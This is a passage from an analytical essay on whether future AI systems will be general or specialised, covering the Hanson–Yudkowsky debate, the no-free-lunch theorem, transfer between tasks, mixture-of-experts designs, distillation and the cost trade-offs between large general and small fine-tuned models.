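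In the 1970s, for example, researchers entered a speech recognition competition with programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. These programs lost to statistical methods that did much more computation, and deep learning later relied even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers dropped hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes once neural networks did better. Go programs improved greatly when their developers turned to search and self-play, in which a program plays against itself.

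Sutton's chess example is less clear-cut. Deep Blue won by massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess, but it also used hand-tuned rules that encoded human knowledge.

The lesson undermines one important reason for specialisation. Feigenbaum's expert systems were narrow because somebody had to write down the knowledge of each field. If a program can learn that knowledge, developers no longer need a different method for every subject.

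Developers who use general learning methods may still end up with a different system for every subject, as DeepMind did when it trained separate AlphaZero players for chess, shogi and Go. Each of Sutton's examples is a success in a single domain. Someone could accept his whole essay and still expect thousands of narrow systems, all trained in the same general way, which is roughly what CAIS describes.

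The argument from general methods to general systems also assumes that training one system on many kinds of task is the best use of extra computing power. Whether it is depends on the task. A Go program can always play another game against itself, so its developers can spend any amount of computing power on Go alone. But a developer of legal AI has a limited supply of legal text. Training on the same documents again soon adds little, and the obvious next step is to train on other kinds of text. This improves the system's legal work only if what it learns from them transfers to law. In language, a lot of learning turned out to transfer between tasks, and the methods that Sutton favoured then produced general systems.

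### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Hanson had been arguing since 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about whether a single AI could rapidly improve itself until it was far ahead of the rest of the world. They called this "foom". The argument involved breadth because Hanson expected capable AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many special-purpose components from different companies. Yudkowsky thought the basic design, or "architecture", mattered more, and that humans had an important architectural improvement over chimpanzees. Hanson thought this was a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture.

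In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and learned first from human games. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both tasks and learned only from self-play. Its cycle of search and training was the same one AlphaZero later used.

*More AI self training victories* (2017) reports that the program played nearly five million games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. It then beat an earlier version by 100 games to none, running on four of Google's specialised chips while the earlier version used 48. *Truth From Zero* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which followed in December, as a generalisation of this program to other two-player games.

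Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains across many fields, yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and got a stronger player. It had also used a simple design and no market of outside suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky conceded that the program "clearly isn't a general AI". But he argued that if AI progress was going to be slow and domain-specific even after AI gained whatever makes people general, progress without that ingredient should not have looked like this.

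Hanson replied that AI had often made rapid progress in narrow domains. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another. People solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and Hanson expected any AI with abilities as broad as the world economy to do the same.

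How much the result should have changed anyone's mind depends on how surprising it was on each view. Evidence *E* multiplies the odds of Yudkowsky's view against Hanson's by

P(*E* | Yudkowsky) / P(*E* | Hanson)

Suppose, for illustration, that such a program had a 60% chance of appearing by then under Yudkowsky's view and a 40% chance under Hanson's. Its appearance would shift the odds toward Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only 1.5. The program was evidence for Yudkowsky, but Hanson was probably right that it was weak evidence, because his own view allowed for powerful narrow tools.

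Go also suited the method unusually well. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the game has a limited set of moves, a definite winner, and no hidden information or chance. He expected the method to work for chess too, and it did within two months. Few tasks outside board games have these properties.

Hanson said the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad. The human brain was arguably one such system, and future AI systems would supply others. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson later named other observations that could change his mind, including two big advances in a row and an unusual concentration of citations on a few machine-learning papers, because bigger advances attract more citations. Both observations concern how lumpy innovation is, so complexity is the better test for breadth.

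Large language models are later examples of broad systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that many of its points about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both models combined a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power, and GPT-3 was substantially better than GPT-2 just because it was bigger. GPT-3 did not beat the best specialised systems on many tasks, but he thought that, without fine-tuning, it was far ahead of any other system across a whole set of tasks.

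*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate by a pseudonymous writer, says Hanson was partly right about the importance of human knowledge. GPT-4 learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written. The paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 authors for its data section, more than for the model's architecture. But Hanson had also thought well of Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world by hand, and language models have far surpassed it.

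Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had generalised more, with a simpler design, than even he had argued it should. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". The reviewer searched the roughly 700-page text of the debate and could not find the remark. The reviewer concludes that neither man made clear enough predictions on these points to claim victory.

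The outcome is clearer on breadth than on which of the two men was more accurate overall. By Hanson's test of complexity, the strong, broad systems turned out to have a fairly simple design and an enormous amount of learned content. He was right that they would need the content, but a single network could learn it, so the need for a lot of knowledge was not a good reason to expect many separate systems.

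### A single case, and a biased one

The human precedent rests on one example, and not a random one. Anyone who asks how intelligence arises already belongs to an intelligent species. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with two hypotheses. On the first, human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. On the other, it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Observers on either kind of planet will find intelligence in their own past, so

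P(we find it | easy) = P(we find it | hard) = 1

and the finding cannot tell us which hypothesis is true. Some philosophers would count our existence as evidence that observers are common, which favours the easy hypothesis, but others think this settles too much before anyone looks at the biology.

Shulman and Bostrom answer this by looking for intelligence outside our own ancestry, where the selection effect does not guarantee that it evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate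 Animals* (2025) reports that complex neural circuits probably arose independently in birds and mammals.

Shulman and Bostrom are cautious about these cases. A crow's brain may work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human-level intelligence, just as nobody can easily turn a chess program into a general AI. All these animals also inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once and might have been very unlikely to evolve. No other species has reached human level, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first.

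Their paper is about how hard intelligence is to produce, but the same animals are also evidence about breadth. Crows make tools, hide food, deceive thieves and learn from one another, all with one brain, so human breadth is less likely to be a fluke. This doesn't rebut Drexler's point about animals, because crows and octopuses, unlike software, also have to live their whole lives with one brain.

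The source of human breadth is also somewhat uncertain. Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who attributes our success mainly to learning from each other. Three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of a set of intelligence tests, and better only at social learning. If Henrich is right, human civilisation looks rather like Drexler's collection of services, with most people contributing a specialty. But nearly all of those specialists could have learned a different trade when starting out as children, and a language model can learn from the writings of people in every trade.

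## The case that limited resources always favour specialists

The human precedent depends on people being general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general only because we can't see what we are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Bats find their way by echo, which people cannot do well.

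The case for specialised AI depends mainly on limited resources. A developer has a finite amount of energy. Using it on a few tasks should give better results on those tasks than spreading it over many, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each approaches zero. Its proponents find the same trade-off in ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. Competition also removes firms that don't perform well enough, and they expect it to remove AI models that are too costly or inaccurate for a particular field.

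These comparisons support the argument less than they seem to. Rats and crows are generalists and do very well, especially where conditions keep changing. An animal also always has to carry all its equipment, while a general AI system can call a chess engine only when it needs one. Buyers care about price and convenience as well as performance, so a company may prefer one adequate system to ten excellent ones.

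Goldfeder and colleagues say that none of this conflicts with "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton's essay on the success of general methods that use more computing power. As computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. The two views are compatible, since AlphaZero used one general method to train a separate player for each game. But this doesn't settle how much a system gains by concentrating on one task.

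### General or universal?

LeCun had already said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis thinks LeCun has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but argues that its design can still be general, like that of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He says such a system could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data, and he considers brains and foundation models to be approximate examples. He also finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

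Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither universal nor general intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, would mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

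Neither standard is much use for forecasting. A cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, so being one can't be what makes people general. Counting possible problems, on the other hand, makes everything look narrow. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible tables that assign a yes or no to each combination. Nearly all are random lists that nobody would want to learn. By this count a person, ChatGPT and Stockfish are all extremely narrow, but they differ greatly in how much useful work they can do. A better comparison, from Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), is that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, though neither species evolved there.

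### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to mathematics. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, concern how well learning algorithms do across all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out several versions. In one of the simplest, there is a finite set of inputs, each with a true label of 0 or 1. An algorithm *A* sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the rest. Let *L*(*A*, *f*) be the fraction of unseen inputs that it gets wrong when the true labelling is *f*. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the average error is

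E[*L*(*A*, *f*)] = 1/2

for every algorithm *A*. No algorithm does better than guessing at random.

An example with three emails shows why. Each email is either spam (1) or not (0), so there are eight possible labellings. A filter gets the labels of emails 1 and 2 and must predict the label of email 3. The table compares a rule that copies the label of email 2 with one that predicts the opposite label.

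| True labels of emails 1, 2 and 3 | Copy email 2 | Opposite of email 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

All 16 possible rules are right for four of the eight labellings. Whatever the first two labels are, two labellings remain, one with a 0 for email 3 and one with a 1, so any guess is right in exactly one of them.

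*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, compares a general-purpose classifier with a specialised one and notes that they perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so this result does not favour specialists. A specialist has an advantage only if it is given the right kind of problems, and then a generalist might have one too.

Suppose emails 2 and 3 come from the same sender and always have the same label. Only four labellings are possible: 000, 011, 100 and 111. Predicting that email 3 has the same label as email 2 is always right, and predicting the opposite is always wrong. The theorem no longer applies, because the labellings are not all equally likely.

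Structure helps only if the rule fits it. If emails 1 and 2 always match instead, the possible labellings are 000, 001, 110 and 111, and every rule is again right half the time. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the same point, that some uneven distributions still give no algorithm an advantage. And if emails 2 and 3 always differ, guessing the opposite of email 2's label for email 3 is always right. Wolpert (2020) says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems are not a recommendation to treat all problems as equally likely. But he warns that showing real problems to be uneven is not enough to choose an algorithm. The choice depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems that actually come up.

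Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a weaker version that doesn't assume all situations are equally likely. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Goldfeder and colleagues need only this version to say that no algorithm is best for every problem. Their claim is true, but "every problem" includes ones nobody will ever have, such as sorting email in a world where similar messages reliably get opposite labels.

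### What real tasks have in common

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share a tendency to be simple. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all random data is incompressible (at most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more), but real datasets usually compress well. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to make good predictions even though the tables had no spatial structure.

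This is good evidence that one kind of learner can handle many subjects. But the experiments and the theorem both concern learning methods, so the theorem doesn't show that trained systems must be narrow, and the experiments don't show that one trained system should do everything.

How much a learner gives up by being general also matters. The MIRI reply uses a biased coin. A specialist rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. A more general rule, which goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace, starts without knowing the bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

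(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

If the coin's true bias is 0.73, the specialist is better at first. But after 200 flips with 146 heads, the general rule gives 147/202, or about 0.728, so the specialist's remaining advantage is too small to matter much. If the true bias is 0.07, the general rule learns that as well, while the specialist stays wrong forever.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue similarly that, because many planning problems are intractable in the worst case, an agent can avoid the hardest ones by limiting the situations it must handle. This can save a lot of computation, but a general planner can also exploit structure when it finds some, and it doesn't have to solve the worst cases to be useful.

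### Dividing a fixed budget

The argument about finite energy is separate from the theorem, which would hold even with unlimited computing power. The energy argument is stronger, but it assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with any other.

Suppose a developer has a budget *R* to divide equally among *n* tasks, and that training on any other task is worth a fraction *τ* of the same amount of training on the task itself. The effective training for each task is then

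*R*/*n* + *τ*(*R* − *R*/*n*)

With no transfer (*τ* = 0), this falls towards zero as tasks are added, as Goldfeder and colleagues say, but with *τ* = 0.1 it never falls below a tenth of *R*. A specialist that gets the whole budget still does better whenever *τ* is less than 1.

The result changes if the budget grows with the number of tasks. A general model can serve the customers of all *n* specialists, so its developer may be able to spend *nR*. Each task then gets

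*R* + *τ*(*n* − 1)*R*

which is more than a specialist's *R* if *τ* is above zero. With 100 tasks and *τ* = 0.1, it is 10.9 times as much. This is a simplification, because it ignores diminishing returns and assumes that the model is large enough to hold everything. A bigger model also costs more to run. But it shows that limited resources favour specialists only under certain conditions. The most important is the sign of *τ*, which can be negative.

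### When joint training does harm

Negative transfer is what happens when training on one task makes a system worse at another. Tasks can compete for a network's limited capacity, or they can pull its parameters in different directions. Training on task 1 moves the parameters a small step *η* against the gradient **g**₁, the direction in which the error on that task rises fastest. The error on task 2 changes by about

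Δ*L*₂ ≈ −*η* **g**₁ · **g**₂

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, both errors fall. If the gradients conflict, their dot product **g**₁ · **g**₂ is negative and the error on task 2 rises.

Languages provide the largest set of measurements. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their formula for the effective amount of data in a target language has the same form as the calculation above:

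*D*_eff = *D*_target + *τ*₁*D*₁ + *τ*₂*D*₂ + … + *τ*_other*D*_other

Each *D* is the amount of text in a language or group of languages, and *τ* is how much that text helps with the target. Text counts for less each time it is repeated, so a specialist in a language with little text eventually gains almost nothing from more training on that text.

The researchers measured transfer between two languages by training a model on equal parts of both and counting how much text it needed to match a model trained on the target language alone. If it needed exactly twice as much, the second language had neither helped nor harmed, and the pair scored zero. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so on average the second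 language made the target harder to learn. Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with all the others.

This supports Goldfeder and colleagues. However, Longpre and colleagues also found that adding languages harms larger models less, which suggests that much of the harm comes from limited capacity. The models they used to compare pairs of languages had 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have.

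Results are mixed when models learn reasoning through reinforcement learning, practising on problems while a program checks their answers. *Ring-lite* (2025) found that a model trained on maths and code together did worse than models trained on either alone. Training on maths alone even improved coding more than training on code did. The team responded by training on the subjects in separate stages, which still produced a single model. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on maths, code or puzzles sometimes improved performance on the others and sometimes harmed it.

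*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) has the most direct comparison. Its authors started from one model with 4 billion parameters and trained five specialists, in maths, coding, science, following instructions and using tools. They also trained one model on all five subjects mixed together. These are scores on one test from each subject:

| Test | Specialist in that subject | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2025) | 70.4 | 73.4 |
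| Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Using tools (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The joint model beat the subject's own specialist on six of the nine tests. It beat the maths specialist at maths even though only about a quarter of the problems in its 1,000 training steps were mathematical, while the specialist trained on maths alone for 400 steps. On the science test in the table, the maths specialist scored 58.5, beating both the science specialist and the joint model. Training the joint model took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train the five specialists and merge them into one model.

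Joint training also had drawbacks. The coding specialist stayed ahead on both coding tests, and joint training badly damaged the model's ability to check its own reasoning while working. Still, specialists failed to win on six of the nine tests, which is too many for a general rule that specialists win. The models were small and the skills closely related, and one would expect less transfer between skills such as folding proteins and folding laundry, an example from Goldfeder and colleagues.

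### Specialists inside one model

Many large language models use a "mixture of experts", the design mentioned earlier in connection with Google. In each layer, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses 8 of 256 for each token. Goldfeder and colleagues think developers who use this design are conceding that breadth takes too many resources without specialisation.

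Models vary a lot in how far their experts divide up the work by subject. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts several models used for maths, law, medicine and other subjects, and scored each subject from 0 (the same experts as the other subjects, in the same proportions) to 1 (entirely different experts). Medicine scored 0.58 in Qwen3-235B and 0.31 in DeepSeek-R1, and law scored 0.56 and 0.39. Qwen's experts are fairly specialised by subject, while DeepSeek's mostly share the work. Both models are broad, so a general model evidently doesn't need to divide subjects sharply among its experts.

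Even where the division between experts is sharp, they still belong to one model. Routing lets that model have many parameters while using only some of them for each token. This keeps the running cost down and so helps make general systems affordable.

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing. That exception makes their claim much easier to defend but of little use for predicting which products people will build. A single system that did every job in the economy would be consistent with their claim, provided that different parts of the system did different jobs.

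### Specialising on demand

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with one they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because nobody could test an endless list of skills. They favour "world models", which predict the consequences of actions, and learning from unlabelled data, and they doubt that any one design will be enough.

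Speed is sensible to measure, but breadth remains part of the definition because somebody still has to choose the tasks on which to time the system. A program that learns any new board game in an hour but can't learn anything else would score well only if the tasks were board games. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks to those with "utility" and leave others to decide what that means.

A system that met their definition would count as general by the practical test of narrowness, because moving it to a new job would take little work. They acknowledge that their definition is close to one by the AI researcher François Chollet and that they object to calling that kind of ability general, so much of the disagreement is about the word "general".

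There is also a substantive disagreement about what happens after a system has adapted. Adaptation can leave a system general, as when Bashir and colleagues adapted general models to German law without noticeable loss of the models' other abilities. If it always worked as it did for AlphaZero, with a separate player for each game, one general learner would produce many narrow systems, and specialists would outnumber general systems. Users have a general system if it can take on a new job in seconds and keep its old skills, but something much closer to Drexler's collection of services if each new job takes weeks and a separate model.

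## The case for general models adapted into specialised products

Developers can also make specialised systems out of general ones. On this view, a few companies train general models at great cost, and many others adapt them cheaply to particular jobs. Matthew Barnett made this economic argument in 2023 when criticising CAIS, Drexler's model of general capability as a collection of AI services.

Barnett had understood CAIS to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as possible. Automation would then spread slowly, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. He thought this approach made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but would be very wasteful once a good model took around 10²⁵ calculations to train. As with Ngo's shared faculties, training a model once on what the tasks have in common costs less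 than repeating that training for each task.

His example uses invented figures. Suppose that automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating *n* tasks then costs $1,000*n* billion with separate systems and $(999 + *n*) billion with the general model.

| Tasks | Separate models | One general model, adapted | Adapted model, cost per task |
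|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | $101 billion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | $11 billion |

The general model wins from the second task onwards only because of the numbers Barnett picked. If a separate system costs *S*, the general model costs *F* and each adaptation costs *a*, the general model is cheaper when

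*n* > *F* / (*S* − *a*)

With a general model at $50 trillion and the other figures unchanged, it would take 51 tasks.

Adapting a general model costs less than developing one, as Barnett described, but the gap can be smaller than Barnett's. Thomson Reuters' legal model cost much less than developing a leading general model, but far more than a thousandth as much.

### Running costs

Barnett's explanation for why companies would want specialised systems is that they cost less to run. Cheap adaptation alone isn't a reason to specialise, since a company could use the general model as it is. He expects companies to fine-tune a general model and then shrink it as far as the job allows. A chief executive's work might benefit from every ability a model can have, but acceptable translation probably needs far less computing power.

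Whether a separate small model saves money depends on how much work there is for it. Let *E* be the extra cost of making it, *c*_g the general model's running cost per query, and *c*_s the small model's. After *N* queries the small model has saved *N*(*c*_g − *c*_s), so it pays for itself at

*N*\* = *E* / (*c*_g − *c*_s)

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses this formula for a cheap agent that imitates an expensive one, where *E* is the cost of recording the expensive agent at work. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies the same reasoning to labelled examples, which must cost less than the paid queries they replace. At 50 cents a label, 10,000 labels are worth buying only if they replace more than $5,000 of queries. Accuracy can also set a minimum number of labels. In that study, the local model needed 11,274 labels to become more accurate than the paid one.

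### Distillation

A common way to make a small specialist is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to copy a larger one (the teacher). In one version, the student learns from the probability *p*_T(*w*) that the teacher gives each possible next word *w*. Training adjusts the student's own probabilities *p*_S(*w*) to reduce

−Σ *p*_T(*w*) log *p*_S(*w*)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives "car" 0.6 and "vehicle" 0.3, the student learns that either word would do, which it could not learn from a single correct answer.

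Distilling a general model into smaller ones can take relatively little compute. In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), a teacher model with 8 billion parameters processed 1.7 trillion tokens once, and three smaller student models learned from the same output. The whole process took under 12% of the compute used to train the teacher. The students were also general models, so distillation can make a model smaller without specialising it.

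To get a narrow student, the developer trains it on the teacher's answers to one kind of question. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, did this for home-care agencies, where an AI system decides which caregivers to contact about an open shift:

1. A general model, GPT-5.4-nano, made the decisions while the developers improved its instructions. An early version approved only 2 of 49 caregivers because it treated mild preferences as vetoes. Changing one line raised that to 40.
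2. The system recorded every decision along with the exact text the model had seen.
3. The developers removed duplicates and rejections that lacked a proper reason, which left 11,621 training examples.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to give the recorded answers. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.

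The student matched 91% of recorded decisions it had not seen in training, while GPT-5.4-nano matched only 73% of its own recorded decisions when Wang reran it. These results come from replayed cases because the student had not yet gone into service.

A general model is cheaper while the developers are still deciding what the system should do, because they can change its behaviour in minutes by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. A small model makes sense once the task has stopped changing.

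### A worked case

Wang's training run used about a billion tokens. Costbench's *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026* (2026) lists LoRA training for models of this size at $0.48 per million tokens, so the run would cost about $480. Costbench's *Lamini vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* puts the labour of preparing data at $3,000 to $8,000. *E* is therefore $8,480, using the higher labour figure.

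Wang estimates that the student costs up to $0.38 per 1,000 decisions to run. Judging by the size of the training run, the general model uses about 29,000 tokens per decision, nearly all of them input. The table uses the late-2026 input prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, except for the small general model GPT-6 Luna, which is priced at OpenAI's standard rate of $0.10 per million tokens. The last column replaces the $0.38 with Costbench's figure of $4,700 a month for hosting a fine-tuned model.

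| General model | Input cost per 1,000 decisions | Decisions needed to recover $8,480 | Decisions a month needed to cover hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $232 | 37,000 | 20,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $58 | 147,000 | 81,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $2.90 | 3.4 million | 1.6 million |

The small specialist easily beats the most expensive general model, but compares much less favourably with a cheap one. Luna is the fairer comparison, because GPT-5.4-nano was itself a cheap general model. Providers also charge less for text repeated across requests. This discount cut the cost of GPT-5.4-nano from $7.70 to $1.90 per 1,000 decisions and would raise the break-even points in the table.

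Published break-even points can be too favourable to the small model because they assume the hardware is kept busy. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) distilled GPT-4o into a model that classifies brain bleeds in radiology reports. The model cost about $6 to build and saves about $0.0022 a report, so it should recover that cost over three years at about 900 reports a year. But their running cost assumes a chip that works 4,000 hours a year and handles 4,500 reports an hour. At that speed, a year's 900 reports take 12 minutes, so the estimate holds if the hospital has plenty of other uses for the chip.

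The project had other reasons besides cost. A local model keeps patients' data inside the hospital, and its behaviour doesn't change when a supplier releases an update. These reasons can justify a specialised model even if it never pays for itself.

### Small models inside agents

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, make the broadest case for small specialist models. They write about agents, programs in which a language model does a job in many steps, using other software as tools. They call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

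"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that most of the requests an agent makes are narrow and repetitive, such as picking out a date or filling in a form that another program will read. Careful instructions restrict a large model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model fine-tuned for that part should be enough. A 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers could convert an existing agent by recording its requests, removing private data, grouping similar requests, and fine-tuning a small model for each group. They would still use large models for open conversation and general reasoning.

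The authors worked at NVIDIA, though they say the views are their own. NVIDIA profits from the chips that run large models, but its blog post about the paper also promotes the company's small models and related software. Two of the paper's examples of capable small models are NVIDIA's.

Belcak and colleagues guessed that small specialist models could handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the requests in three open-source agents, but they did not build any replacements. They also concede that a central general model may stay cheaper because it is easier to keep in use, and that the industry has a head start with large models.

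NVIDIA promised to publish all replies, but its page has only one letter, from July 2025, and a notice about a backlog. The letter makes the good point that people increasingly see reasoning models as an alternative to agents made of many separate steps. If one model does the whole job in a single train of thought, there are fewer narrow requests to hand over to specialised models.

Later experiments partly support the paper. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Hu and Ramachandran of PayPal tested four small models that had not been fine-tuned on four chores inside an agent, such as approving computer commands and finding relevant past messages. No model clearly beat a simple method that uses no language model, such as keyword search, on any of the four chores. The largest model approved 46% of the commands it should have held back, when the limit was 17%.

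That result counts against small models used without fine-tuning, but Belcak and colleagues recommend fine-tuning them. In Wang's case, fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unusable output from 23% to zero. A small model's performance also depends on how much of the task it controls. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a large model wrote a program and a small one filled in values where the program needed them. A model with 2 billion parameters did this nearly as well as one with 9 billion, but models with fewer than 2 billion solved no tasks when they controlled the process.

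A small model's errors can cost more than the model saves. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), moving an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points in one comparison and 17.5 in another, for about 3 cents more per task. That works out to 10 and 19 cents per extra success. If fixing a failed task costs more than that, the large model is cheaper.

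### Routing between models

Routing lets a system use the cheap model where it is good enough. One method, called a cascade, works query by query. The small model answers first, a check judges the answer, and doubtful cases go to the large model. If a share *q* of queries goes on to the large model, the average cost is

*c*_s + *q* *c*_g

plus the cost of the check. Ignoring the check, this is below *c*_g whenever *q* < 1 − *c*_s/*c*_g. With a small model at a tenth of the price, the cascade saves money unless it passes on 90% of the queries. A poor check can still let wrong answers through.

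A simpler method assigns a model to each step of the program in advance. The program always knows which kind of request it is about to make, so it needs no check, but a hard request of a usually easy kind still goes to the small model. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, using home-automation software that makes five kinds of request. They sent planning and code-writing to a large hosted model and ran the rest on a local machine. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.9%, and the cost fell by 82%.

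Most of the saving came from one step, turning a request such as "turn off the TV" into a command. That step accounted for 81% of the spending because the model had to read a list of every device in the building each time, yet a mid-sized local model did it well. The 82% figure is somewhat high because it counts the local models as free, leaving out the cost of the machine they ran on.

The local models were general ones, not fine-tuned for home automation. Kasnesis and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a system can save money by using smaller models, but not that it needs more specialised ones. Belcak and colleagues treat small size and specialisation as going together. They often do, but the cheapest adequate model for a narrow job may be a small general one.

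### Adapting without a separate model

Giving a general model instructions is an even cheaper way to adapt it. In 2025 OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses as the "tailored option", but it has since closed fine-tuning to new users. Existing customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Tessl, a software company, attributes the change partly to better general models, which need less fine-tuning.

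OpenAI still sells specialised versions of its models, but they don't reduce the customer's running costs. Its legal configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as the ordinary model, and its cybersecurity version of GPT-6 costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. This fits Barnett's view that general models are expensive and adapting them is cheap, but not his reason for expecting specialised models. If a page of instructions is enough to adapt a general model, the specialised product may not contain a specialised model.

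### What this position predicts

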